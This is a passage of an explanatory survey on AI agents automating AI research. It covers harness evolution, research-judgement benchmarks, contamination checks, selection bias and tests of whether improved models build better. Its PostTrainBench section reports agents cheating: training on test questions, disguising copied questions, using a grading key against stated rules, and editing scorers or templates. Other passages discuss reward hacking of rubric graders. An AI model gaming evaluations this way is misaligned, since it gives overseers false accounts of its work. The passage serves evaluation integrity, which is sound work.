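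Part of the difference arises because a stronger model has fewer failures left to fix. But the Terminal-Bench search also removed a larger share of Gemini's failures (40%) than of Opus's (23%). On SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used, the two models gained 2.2 and 1.8 points, about a tenth of the remaining failures in each case. Opus also gained the most of the four models on HarnessDev's new tasks. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) reports that the benefit from an updated harness neither rises nor falls steadily with a model's ability.

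So the weaker model's advantage appears mainly on the tasks used for the search, where overfitting is also greatest. Advice that compensates for a weakness will lose its value once training removes the weakness. Other parts of a harness do work that better weights can't replace, such as saving progress in case a session ends, running tests or blocking dangerous commands. Models still leave some of this out when they write harnesses themselves. Of the 18 code harnesses they built for HarnessDev, only one saved its progress at regular intervals.

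### What a fixed model can gain

Better software can give a fixed model information it lacks, tools for calculations it does badly, memory beyond its context, and repeated attempts with a check on each. Gemini 3.5 Flash with its evolved harness scored higher on Terminal-Bench than Opus 4.8 with the original harness. On SWE-bench Verified it scored three points lower, so the software made up for the weaker model only on the benchmark used for the search.

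The weights don't set a strict upper limit, because a harness can contain any program, including one that solves the tasks by itself, as in ALFWorld. But a model that edits its own harness can add only programs it can come up with, whereas in AIDE² a stronger model could pass on some of its knowledge as code. Still, the editor's strength may matter less than expected. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* found that updates from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, helped about as much as those from Claude Opus 4.6. This may be because most of the available gains come from fixes that are easy to find.

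The evaluator also limits improvement. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. An Anthropic engineer improved Claude's front-end design and long coding runs through prompts and harness changes, but reports that both "eventually hit ceilings". The engineer then turned to a design in which one agent produces work and another grades it. A ceiling may therefore come from one kind of harness rather than from the model.

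If the model always gets a step of a task wrong, and no tool or stored procedure can do that step instead, changing the prompts or adding attempts won't help, and the weights have to change. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) notes that SIA, which updates the weights and harness together, did better than it did with harness changes alone.

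## Choosing which experiments to run

When changes to a harness stop helping, someone has to decide whether to keep trying or to retrain the model. All four jobs involve such decisions: which data filter, reward or kernel to try next, when to give up on an idea, and whether a small gain is real. Researchers call the ability to make these decisions well research judgement, or research taste.

Choosing experiments well matters more as agents speed up the rest of the work. Suppose a team has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, but its programmers can set up only 40, and one idea in ten works. The team finds four improvements a month. If agents take over the programming, it can run all 100 experiments and find ten. More agents won't help after that, because all the chips are in use. Picking ideas that work one time in five would double the number of improvements, as would buying twice as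 many chips. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with Claude, already produce far more ideas than the company can pursue.

Judgement is hard to measure because a project's outcome also depends on programming skill and luck, and may arrive long after the decision. Some tests use researchers' opinions instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish, and the AI proposals matched at only 18% of the human level. But researchers can be wrong about what will work, so disagreeing with them is not always a mistake.

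### A test with a clear score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) judged choices of experiment by their results. To separate judgement from programming skill, it had the model under test describe each experiment in words, without writing any of the code. A fixed coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, then carried out the experiment on one H100 and reported back. Human experts worked through the same coding agent and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

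The eight tasks included choosing pre-training data, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences. In a sample task that the benchmark doesn't use, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of 5 billion in nine languages. An attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. They then calculated

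compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed / chip-hours the model needed

for the same score, namely the final score of whichever did worse. If an expert finishes after 40 hours and the model passes that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including pay.

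The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because scores usually rise slowly late in a run. A model that would finish only slightly ahead can therefore pass the expert's final score many hours before the expert reaches it, so a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean the results are 2.3 times as good.

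The models still had weaknesses. The best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 submissions with the published literature, and none contained a new component. The experts' submissions did not contain one either, so the tasks did not require invention.

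The clear score helped the models considerably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison favors the experts, who had seen their scores. Still, the agents in RSI Arena had similar trouble when they needed to write their own tests. *TasteVal* also gives the model its problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can find one worth solving.

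### Picking the next step

Anthropic tested its models' judgement using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, gave various models the session up to that point, and asked each to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each proposal with what the researcher did. It rated the model's proposal better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026.

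At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time after a bad human choice and 20% after a good one, it would beat researchers overall only if they chose badly at more than two-thirds of steps. The 20% may understate the models' ability, because the judge had evidence that the human's step had worked but no result for the alternative. The same hindsight helped the models on the first set. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since both models faced the same moments.

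*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could choose the better of two directions in software and machine-learning projects. It collected 502 points where two attempts had diverged, or where an agent had abandoned one approach for another that worked, and used the agents' later results to determine which direction was better. The model read the record up to that point and chose a direction. It answered twice, with the options in either order, and had to be right both times, so guessing at random would score 25%.

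The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. On average, models scored 62.3% when the record already contained a fact that ruled out one option, but 21.0% when the deciding evidence would appear only after further work. Letting two of the models reason for longer made almost no difference. Researchers often have to choose a direction before the evidence is in, but some of these choices may have been impossible to get right at the time, so the 21.0% score doesn't prove poor judgement.

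### Nine agents and one score

An agent can make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas, as Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on weak supervision showed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which closed 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two humans. Training a model took less than two hours, and the agents could submit unlimited results for scoring.

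The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the two humans only tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more combined working time. People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans. In early trials, the agents also did much worse when the vague directions were replaced with a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded good didn't work.

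In the transfer tests in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second best recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, and it says most alignment problems lack one.

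A follow-up got better results on larger models. Anthropic gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, each with its own benchmarks, and their best methods worked on unseen tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 also tried to reduce misbehaviour in an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, close to the released model's 72%.

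The agents mostly refined published methods. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of their proposals used the same known technique. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. The researchers could not test and revise their proposals, so the difference reflects the value of feedback as much as the agents' ability.

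### Sticking with the first plan

Feedback helps only if the agent will change its plan in response. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang et al., 2026) looked for such changes in 1,338 of the ten-hour runs on PostTrainBench. It defined a strategy as the choice of training algorithm, data source and training stages, and counted everything else, such as fixing bugs or adjusting the learning rate, as execution.

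Agents changed strategy between consecutive training runs in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%). Their initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all of the model's parameters, while Codex usually trained a small set of added parameters. Lim and colleagues have no comparable figure for people, who might not switch often in ten hours either. But agents rarely switched even on competition mathematics, where their scores stayed close to zero.

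To find out what was missing, the team had Opus 4.6 train a model with 1.7 billion parameters and gave it a journal, a library of practical advice and a second agent to review its results. The agent closed 75% of the gap to the official model, up from 49%, but its strategy stayed the same. In three runs the team examined closely, it followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, the Python test, the reviewer recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The agent wrote a script for it but never ran it, and fine-tuned the model 14 times instead. When a person persuaded the agent to choose reinforcement learning before training began, it stuck to that choice just as firmly.

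Finally, Lim and colleagues restarted one completed run on each of three tests from the middle. They tried two instructions on each run, one telling the agent to reconsider its strategy and the other telling it to switch to a particular new one. The last column of the table shows the average for separate runs that had the same journal, library and reviewer but neither instruction.

| Test | Original run | Told to reconsider | Told what to switch to | Average of separate runs |
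|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% | 77.3% |
| Python functions | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1.7 of 30 |

The specific instruction helped every time, but the general one did not, because the agent reaffirmed its plan and kept fine-tuning. However, the original runs seem to have been poor, since the last column shows that switching only brought the Python run up to the average and left the arithmetic run well below it. Lim and colleagues also chose when to switch, and to which strategy, after seeing how each run had ended. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this agent stays with a failing plan, but weak evidence that a new strategy works better than carrying out the old one well.

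The same problem appeared in a more open-ended test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

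The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to the authors' own. They then rejected those ideas based on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when the team repeated one of the projects with it. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Stronger models have come out since.

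### Can training supply judgement?

Anthropic suggests that models may acquire research taste just as they acquired other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny. The best evidence for this is the trend in *TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn think may be only a by-product of general progress. If so, training models directly for taste could speed it up. Pan and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They showed a teacher model which direction had turned out better, then trained a student model on the teacher's reasoning. The student made better choices on new tasks and completed more software tasks.

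Agents could produce a lot of this training material themselves. Lim and colleagues propose splitting a run into two copies, one that continues with its strategy and one that switches. Comparing their outcomes shows which decision was better, and a developer could reward the agent for making the better decision.

The opposing argument is that the most important decisions don't give enough feedback to learn from. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out that finding out which ideas are good takes real results, which are scarce and arrive long after someone has the idea. Feedback is also more expensive for some decisions than for others. A leading company can easily afford 1,000 practice runs on tasks like those in *TasteVal*, which would cost $282,000 at $282 each, but testing whether one pre-training idea works at full scale can cost millions. It may become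 clear whether a problem was worth choosing only after other researchers have built on the answer.

The two sides' best evidence concerns different decisions. Models are already good at choosing quick experiments with a clear score, and more training will probably make them better. The two sides disagree about whether that skill will carry over to slow, expensive decisions. It might, because people also learn much of their judgement from small experiments. But the two rejected papers, and the models' poor results in *The Tasteful Agent* when the evidence comes late, are reasons for doubt.

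### Progress without good judgement

Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good research taste. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people spend their time choosing directions, which is a few per cent of the work, each of them can direct far more research. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* makes a similar case for agents that write code, watch experiments and spot anomalies. Developers already know how to train these skills, which shorten the time between a researcher's idea and its result.

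Trying more ideas could also replace some of the judgement. Wen and colleagues ask whether research needs taste at all, or just a diverse enough set of ideas. Diversity helped a lot in their experiment, but each idea took only a couple of hours to train and received an objective score. A team that has the budget for only three large training runs can't try many ideas, so it still has to choose well.

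In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that agents will speed up narrow tasks such as improving efficiency, but they don't expect this to lead to explosive progress. They disclose that they are known for this position and that it could influence their research. They doubt that the gains will compound, and compounding is also the weaker part of Anthropic's argument. Automating routine work can make research much faster once, but progress keeps accelerating only if each new model speeds up the work again. That becomes harder once the main delay is people deciding what to do next.

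## Checking that a measured gain is real

An agent that improves AI systems keeps changes that raise its score. If the score is wrong, the agent keeps the wrong changes and builds on them in later rounds. Readers can use eight steps to check a claim that an agent has automated part of this work. The first three often need only the published numbers, while the later ones need access to the system.

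1. Compare the result with the best simple alternative as well as with the starting point. On PostTrainBench, that alternative is a prompt with a few worked examples. A weak baseline produces a large gain that mostly disappears against a competent default, as happened with many kernel speed-ups. A claim that one model is better than another has a similar problem if only one developer prepared for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, giving every model the same preparation first ranks them by their underlying quality.
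2. Give both sides the same budget of computing, time, model fees and human help. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 13.8 on PostTrainBench at its medium reasoning setting and 17.8 at its high one, but it used 2.8 times as many tokens. When extra spending explains a gain, the lead vanishes at equal cost.
3. Repeat the runs. A gain is suspect if it is no larger than the difference between two identical runs, or if the developer gives only the best result. GPT-5.3 Codex's scores at the high setting had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so part of its 4-point gain may be luck.
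4. Test on questions the agent has never seen or received scores for. When a gain comes from overfitting, the practice score keeps rising while the score on new questions stays flat, as with some of the evolved harnesses. PostTrainBench lacks this protection, because agents can run the real test as often as they like. Even an honest agent can pick a version that happened to do well on it.
5. Keep the scorer out of the agent's reach. If an agent has tampered with the scorer, a clean copy will give the same model a lower score. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) describes a system whose agents cannot change the evaluation scripts. It also stores a digital fingerprint of the training data, so an auditor can later confirm what the agent used.
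6. Search the training data for test questions. A contaminated model typically does much better on a well-known test than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty.
7. Try the improved system on other tasks and, if the gain comes from a training method, on larger models. A narrow gain shrinks towards zero as the tasks become less like the ones used in the search.
8. Look at what got worse. A rising target score can hide losses on tests that nobody included in the goal. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) had six agent set-ups train models that handle images and sound. In one comparison, accuracy on a test outside the goal changed by less than two points for four of the set-ups but fell by 9.9 and 8.0 points for the other two. In RSI Arena, the loss was in safety.

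### Finding leaked test questions

Even a small amount of contamination can noticeably raise a benchmark score. Nvidia checked the post-training data for its Nemotron 3.5 models against 30 benchmarks, looking for exact copies, paraphrases and leaked answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the team removed only 0.09% of the training samples, but those samples matched 6% of the benchmark questions. If a model would otherwise get half of those questions right and the leak lets it answer all of them, its score rises by 3 points, which is at least as large as many of the gains that agents report. According to the paper, contamination can also make the final model worse, because developers use the same benchmarks to choose checkpoints.

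A search that finds no test questions in the training data does not prove that none are there. For *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, the team compared every eight-word phrase in its mathematics and science tests with the training data. It then used a second model to find passages with similar meaning and checked the closest matches by hand. The team still says it cannot rule out all leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives the same warning about its search of four base models for questions from 20 benchmarks.

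The model's behaviour can also suggest that benchmark tasks leaked into its training data. In one case from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro followed a prohibition that it attributed to its instructions, although the task contained no such rule, and its answer fell within the hidden range that the test accepts. It may have seen another version of the task during training.

Another method is to change a question's surface details while keeping the underlying problem the same. SLR-Bench tests whether a model can find the rule behind a set of examples, such as "plants with purple leaves are toxic". A model can pass a simple check by just listing the toxic plants, so the benchmark renames the plants and checks again. The list then fails, but the real rule still works. Renaming can also expose some memorised answers.

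An agent can produce a contaminated result without breaking any rule. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) planted five copies of the questions from two tests early in a training run of 25 billion tokens. Further training on clean text hid the leak. When they fine-tuned the model on one test's legitimate practice questions, the effect came back and raised the score above that of a clean model. An agent that starts from such a base model could get credit for a gain that comes from the leak.

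### How agents broke the rules on PostTrainBench

Some PostTrainBench agents receive a key to a paid OpenAI service that grades answers, and are told to use it only for grading. Rank and colleagues found agents breaking this rule and the benchmark's general rules against cheating.

The most common form of cheating was training on test questions. Some agents loaded the test directly, and others put its questions into their own training data as supposedly new examples, in one case with cosmetic changes. A few wrote examples aimed at questions their model had got wrong. This last method is close to legitimate practice, since good engineers also study a model's mistakes. It becomes cheating when the agent teaches the model the test's answers instead of the skill behind them.

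After its own attempts had produced only garbage, Kimi K2.5 submitted a model that the model's developer had already post-trained. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used the key to generate training data without permission. About two and a half hours into its run, it noted that the rules did not allow this. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it did it anyway. The instruction had probably dropped out of its limited context by then.

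To detect such cases, a separate agent running GPT-5.1 Codex read the code from each run and looked for test data and forbidden models. It was instructed to treat unclear cases of overlap as violations. A flagged run received the base model's score, which only removes the gain, so an agent whose honest attempts have failed has little to lose by cheating. The judging agent can also miss violations or flag runs that followed the rules.

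The audit of newly added agents flagged five of them a total of 23 times. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, had 12 flags in 84 runs, or 14%, and eight of those were on HumanEval, the Python test. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents seem better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general link with capability is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as high as Opus and had no flags, while the less capable Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 each had several. Capability may matter more for how well an agent hides a violation, since Opus was the one that disguised copied questions.

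*To Train or To Game*, from the newsletter thinkingaides, blames the benchmark's design. It argues that an agent rewarded only for a higher number has no reason to prefer real training to gaming, and that penalizing gaming afterwards doesn't change this. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested part of this argument. With PostTrainBench's original rules, none of its initial runs showed cheating, even when the researchers pressured the agent or set impossible targets. When they removed the four explicit prohibitions, agents cheated in four of five runs. In another small comparison, adding only an instruction to keep a log ended explicit cheating in all three runs. Clear rules evidently help a lot, but Opus was flagged 12 times with the prohibitions in place, so someone still has to audit the runs.

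The benchmark's team has tightened the rules as agents found gaps. Under the simpler instructions of early versions, one agent edited the scoring software and another downloaded a finished model. The team then added explicit prohibitions and the judge. In March 2026, the team repeated runs for five models because agents had edited the template that formats conversations for the test. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 tightened the rules further, so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable.

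Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* goes further, requiring a complete record of every successful attempt. An attempt that exploits a loophole, such as finding the solution online, scores zero. If the organisers find deliberate cheating, they remove the whole submission and decide whether the organisation may submit again.

### A-Evolve-Training

A score can mislead even when every agent follows the rules. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, June 2026) describes a case in which the system detected this. The Amazon team entered its agents in a public contest to make Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano better at logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model must work out a hidden rule from examples and apply it.

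People wrote and checked the initial training code. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from a fresh copy of it. One ran the code unchanged to measure random variation, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as adjusting the data mix or the training schedule. Another agent then summarised the results and looked up the contest's public leaderboard. A "meta agent" rewrote the search instructions for the next round but could not edit its own standing rules. No person intervened between the first round and the final submission.

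| Round | Development score | Public leaderboard | What the agents worked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | Code written by people |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Basic training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combining the improvements |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | The weakest type of puzzle |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | A better balance of puzzle types |

In the third round, agents concentrated on equation puzzles, where the model's score had long been stuck at about 0.65. They raised that score to as much as 0.82 and the overall development score to a record, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. In another trial, which gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the model got worse at them but its leaderboard score did not fall. The meta agent concluded that equation puzzles were not what was limiting the leaderboard score. For the fourth round, it asked for changes that might lower the development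 score but improve the leaderboard score, and the resulting changes did both.

Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the loop changed what counted as evidence. That is only partly fair, since people had written into the meta agent's standing rules that the leaderboard was authoritative and that the agent should use any gap between the two scores to judge the development score. The loop applied a good rule correctly and worked out what to try next. Without the leaderboard score, it would have mistaken round three for its biggest success.

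The final score of 0.86 was close to the best human entry's 0.87 and put the system eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on the public leaderboard. This is a strong result, but not a final ranking. Nvidia's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the contest used a separate, private leaderboard for final scoring, and Shi and colleagues report only the public one. The loop also read the public leaderboard after every round and used it to choose its direction, so by the end the leaderboard was no longer an independent test. The last two rounds gained just 0.01 each, and the team ran the campaign only once, on one model and one benchmark.

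The contest also accepted only a small set of added parameters, not a fully retrained model, so the task was much narrower than the "end-to-end post-training of a frontier-class model" that the paper sets as its standard. The team has also run the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but it has no human results to compare with those runs.

### Why repeated selection inflates the gain

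As with harness edits, the version with the best score may simply be the luckiest, and the problem grows with every round. Suppose a system answers each of 100 test questions correctly half the time. Its score will typically be off by 5 points. If an agent makes ten changes per round and none has any effect, the best score so far will grow like this:

| Rounds | Versions tried | Expected best score | True score |
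|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 57.7 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 61.2 | 50 |
| 20 | 200 | 63.7 | 50 |

The chart of this search would show steady progress even though the system never improved. Adding up the gains from separate rounds makes the error larger. If the agent retests the current system at the start of each round and compares it with the best of ten new versions, it will measure an average gain of 7.7 points per round. After five rounds, these false gains add up to about 38 points.

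Usually some changes do help. If the real effects of the changes vary around zero with standard deviation s, and the measurement error has standard deviation e, then under the usual bell-curve assumption

real share of the winner's apparent gain = s² / (s² + e²)

Early in a search, s might be 5 points, the same as e. The best of ten versions will then appear 10.9 points better, and half of that gain will be real. Later, when the agent has used up the easy improvements, s might be 1 point. The best of ten will still appear 7.8 points better, but only 0.3 points of that will be real. The measured gain therefore falls by less than a third, while the real gain falls almost to zero. The agent will also keep some harmful changes that scored well by chance, and later versions will build on them.

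Selection bias can be avoided by choosing the winner first and then testing it and the original on fresh questions. The second score is free of the bias because it played no part in the choice. The bias returns once the agent uses that score to pick later versions, as A-Evolve-Training did with the leaderboard. Using more questions also helps, but reducing the typical error from 5 points to 1 takes 2,500 questions instead of 100.

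### When no program can check the answer

A gain on fresh questions can still be false if the grader is unreliable. Developers often have a language model grade essays, advice or research papers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. A grader that learned from similar data may share the habits of the model it grades and miss the same errors. Training on its grades can then teach a model to write what the grader scores highly, even if the work is no better. Kimi K2.5 took a similar shortcut on PostTrainBench when it read the medical test's grading criteria and wrote training data to match them.

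*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained models against one grader and evaluated them with three others from different model families. If the training grader's scores rise and the other three graders' scores don't, the model has learned to exploit the training grader. The paper also considers rubrics that leave out something important. Adding graders that apply the same rubric won't fix that, because an answer can meet every criterion and still be bad.

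Graders rely less on taste when the criteria are more specific. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write software documentation, has 3,273 criteria for 205 tasks, about 16 per task. Each covers one thing a reviewer could observe. For example, a criterion might require the text to state that later settings override earlier ones, rather than to explain a feature well. A model can check such a criterion more reliably than it can grade overall quality, but someone who knows the subject has to write the criteria.

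Human votes are a standard independent of the models, but voters have their own biases, such as the preference for long answers in RSI Arena. Small gains also take many votes to detect. It takes about 1,200 votes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 54% win rate from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, but each agent in RSI Arena received fewer than 300.

Experts can judge things that most voters can't, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion. A model's review can still help find problems, as it did with the two rejected agent-written papers described earlier, even if people have to decide which problems are fatal.

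Expert review is too slow and expensive for every round of a search. A developer can have models grade every version, then have experts grade a random sample of work from the first and last versions without knowing which is which. If the models' grades rise a lot and the experts' grades don't rise, the system has probably learned to satisfy the model graders.

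## Whether a better model becomes a better builder

An improvement an agent makes can pass all of these checks and still not help with the next round of building. In a closed loop, the improved system has to do that round itself, and it may be no better at building than the system it replaced. For example, a model that has become better at medical conversations won't necessarily be better at choosing training data.

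### A test for a better builder

Chen and colleagues call the test for a better builder a swap test. The old and the new system each improve a copy of the same starting system on the same budget, and an evaluator that neither has had access to scores the results. If I is the improver, as before, then

builder gain = E[ V( I_new(X, c) ) ] − E[ V( I_old(X, c) ) ]

X is the starting system and c is the budget, which covers computing, time, model fees and human help. V is the hidden evaluator's score, and E is the average over repeated runs.

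Suppose model A scores 40 on the hidden test. It spends 1,000 chip-hours improving a copy of itself and produces model B, which scores 50. B then spends 1,000 chip-hours improving a copy of itself and produces model C, which scores 56. B is clearly a better product than A. To find out whether B is also a better builder, give A the job that B had, which is to improve a copy of B with 1,000 chip-hours. Three of the possible results are:

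| A's successor to B | B's successor to B | Builder gain | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 56 | 0 | B is a better product but builds no better than A |
| 53 | 56 | +3 | B is a better product and a better builder |
| 58 | 56 | −2 | B is a better product but a worse builder |

The original scores of 40, 50 and 56 fit all three rows. The gains shrank from 10 points to 6, but that could happen even if B is a better builder, because a good model is harder to improve than a poor one. Growing gains don't settle the question either, since an unchanged builder may have reached a system with a fault that was easy to fix. Chen and colleagues give an example in which two starting systems both score zero, and any builder gains 0.1 from one and 0.8 from the other. The two starting systems therefore have to be identical, not just equal in score.

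The test also needs repeated runs. If the scores of a builder's successors have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, comparing two builders with one run each gives a standard error of 2.8 points on the difference, almost as large as the 3-point gain in the table. With ten runs each, the standard error falls to 0.9 points.

Many studies compare a run in which the builder can change with one in which it stays fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. These studies don't test a later builder against an earlier one on the same job.

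### The few direct comparisons

Four studies in the audit by Chen and colleagues used a swap test at a matched budget to support a claim of a better improver, and their results were mostly positive. MetaRSI has the clearest numbers. Its researchers made two copies of one system, then had the original improver work on one copy and the updated improver work on the other. The original raised its copy's score by 4.9 points and the updated one raised its copy's score by 7.2, so the builder gain was 2.3 points.

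STOP, a program from 2024 that uses a language model to improve code, also improved its own code. The new version improved code better than the original when it ran on GPT-4, but not when it ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A third system, Sivia, learned a better procedure for updating an agent's skills. The fourth, Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, also retrained its model.

Weco's test of a new AIDE² agent in the outer loop was inconclusive. The company calls this an ignition test in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Chen and colleagues report that each agent had three runs, and the two sets ended at 0.780 and 0.782.

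### Learning to build from stronger models

A developer can also train a model directly to be a better builder. Gao and colleagues did this for post-training with RSI-Dojo, a set of 281 practice environments. An automatic pipeline searched an existing collection of tests and three years of papers from leading conferences for datasets that could measure the effect of post-training. Agents then set up each test and checked that its scoring code ran. The pipeline dropped tests whose scores were unstable or could not separate a small model from a stronger one.

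Frontier models then worked in these environments as post-training agents, for up to five hours at a time. The team gave them extra instructions about common mistakes, such as failing to teach a model when to stop. It threw out sessions in which the agent cheated, made one of these mistakes, or failed to improve the model. The team then fine-tuned two open Qwen models on the records of the remaining 324 sessions.

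Learning from the sessions raised the 35-billion-parameter model's score on PostTrainBench from 13.08 to 29.95, and the 9-billion-parameter model's from 7.72 to 16.46. Untrained base models score 7.5, so the smaller agent had achieved almost nothing before. In the same set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 27.80 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.36. The tests left out the extra instructions, but every agent still had the general procedures from AutoTrainess.

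These results meet most of the conditions for a swap test. The old and new versions of the agent started from the same four small base models, had the same ten hours for each task, and were scored on the models they produced. Agents on PostTrainBench can run the test themselves, so it was not hidden. But the 17-point gain is much larger than the usual variation between runs, so the 35-billion-parameter model became a better builder of small models.

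It did so by imitating stronger models, though, not by improving itself. Those models supplied the examples, and people designed the filters and ran the training. Because the team kept only successful sessions, the agent can do better than the stronger models' average session, but nothing in the method would take it far beyond their best. The published gain also comes from a single round of training. To improve itself, the agent would have to generate the next set of sessions, learn from its own successes, and become better still as a result. The models it trains are also far smaller than it is, so the results don't show that it could post-train its own successor.

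*Frontis-MA1* adds learning from the model's own attempts. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write and improve machine-learning programs, such as one that detects whale calls in recordings. The model learned four operations: drafting a program, improving it, debugging it, and combining two programs into one. It first trained on 26,259 examples of successful work distilled from stronger models. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote programs, a sandbox ran them, and the best in each group earned most of the reward.

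The team tested the original and trained models in the same search harness on 22 past data-science contests, with 12 hours on one consumer graphics card for each. Over three runs, the original model won medals in 26 of 66 attempts and the trained model in 40. On ten tasks from published scientific papers, the trained model matched or beat the published result on seven, and the original did so on five.

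With the harness and budget fixed, this is a fair comparison of two builders, and the trained one is better. But it builds contest programs, and these don't help build the next version of Frontis-MA1. Classification and regression, such as detecting whales, make up 87% of the practice tasks. There was again only one round, and the medal counts don't show how much the model learned from its teachers and how much it learned by itself. Yang and colleagues say the system does not yet achieve recursive self-improvement, and note that the search procedure stays largely fixed and the agent takes part in only a small share of AI development.

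### Learning from their own work

In SIA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides when to change the harness or the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and which training algorithm to use. Hebbar and colleagues also tested the system on LawBench, where the task is to match each description of a Chinese criminal case to one of 191 charges. Harness edits raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, where it stalled. Claude then switched to reinforcement learning, which raised it to 70.1%.

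That figure is probably too high, because the programs that earned rewards during training ran on the test cases themselves. More importantly, SIA cannot show that a better model becomes a better builder, whatever its score, because the improved model does none of the improving and Claude stays the same throughout. People supplied the task description, the scoring program and the training system.

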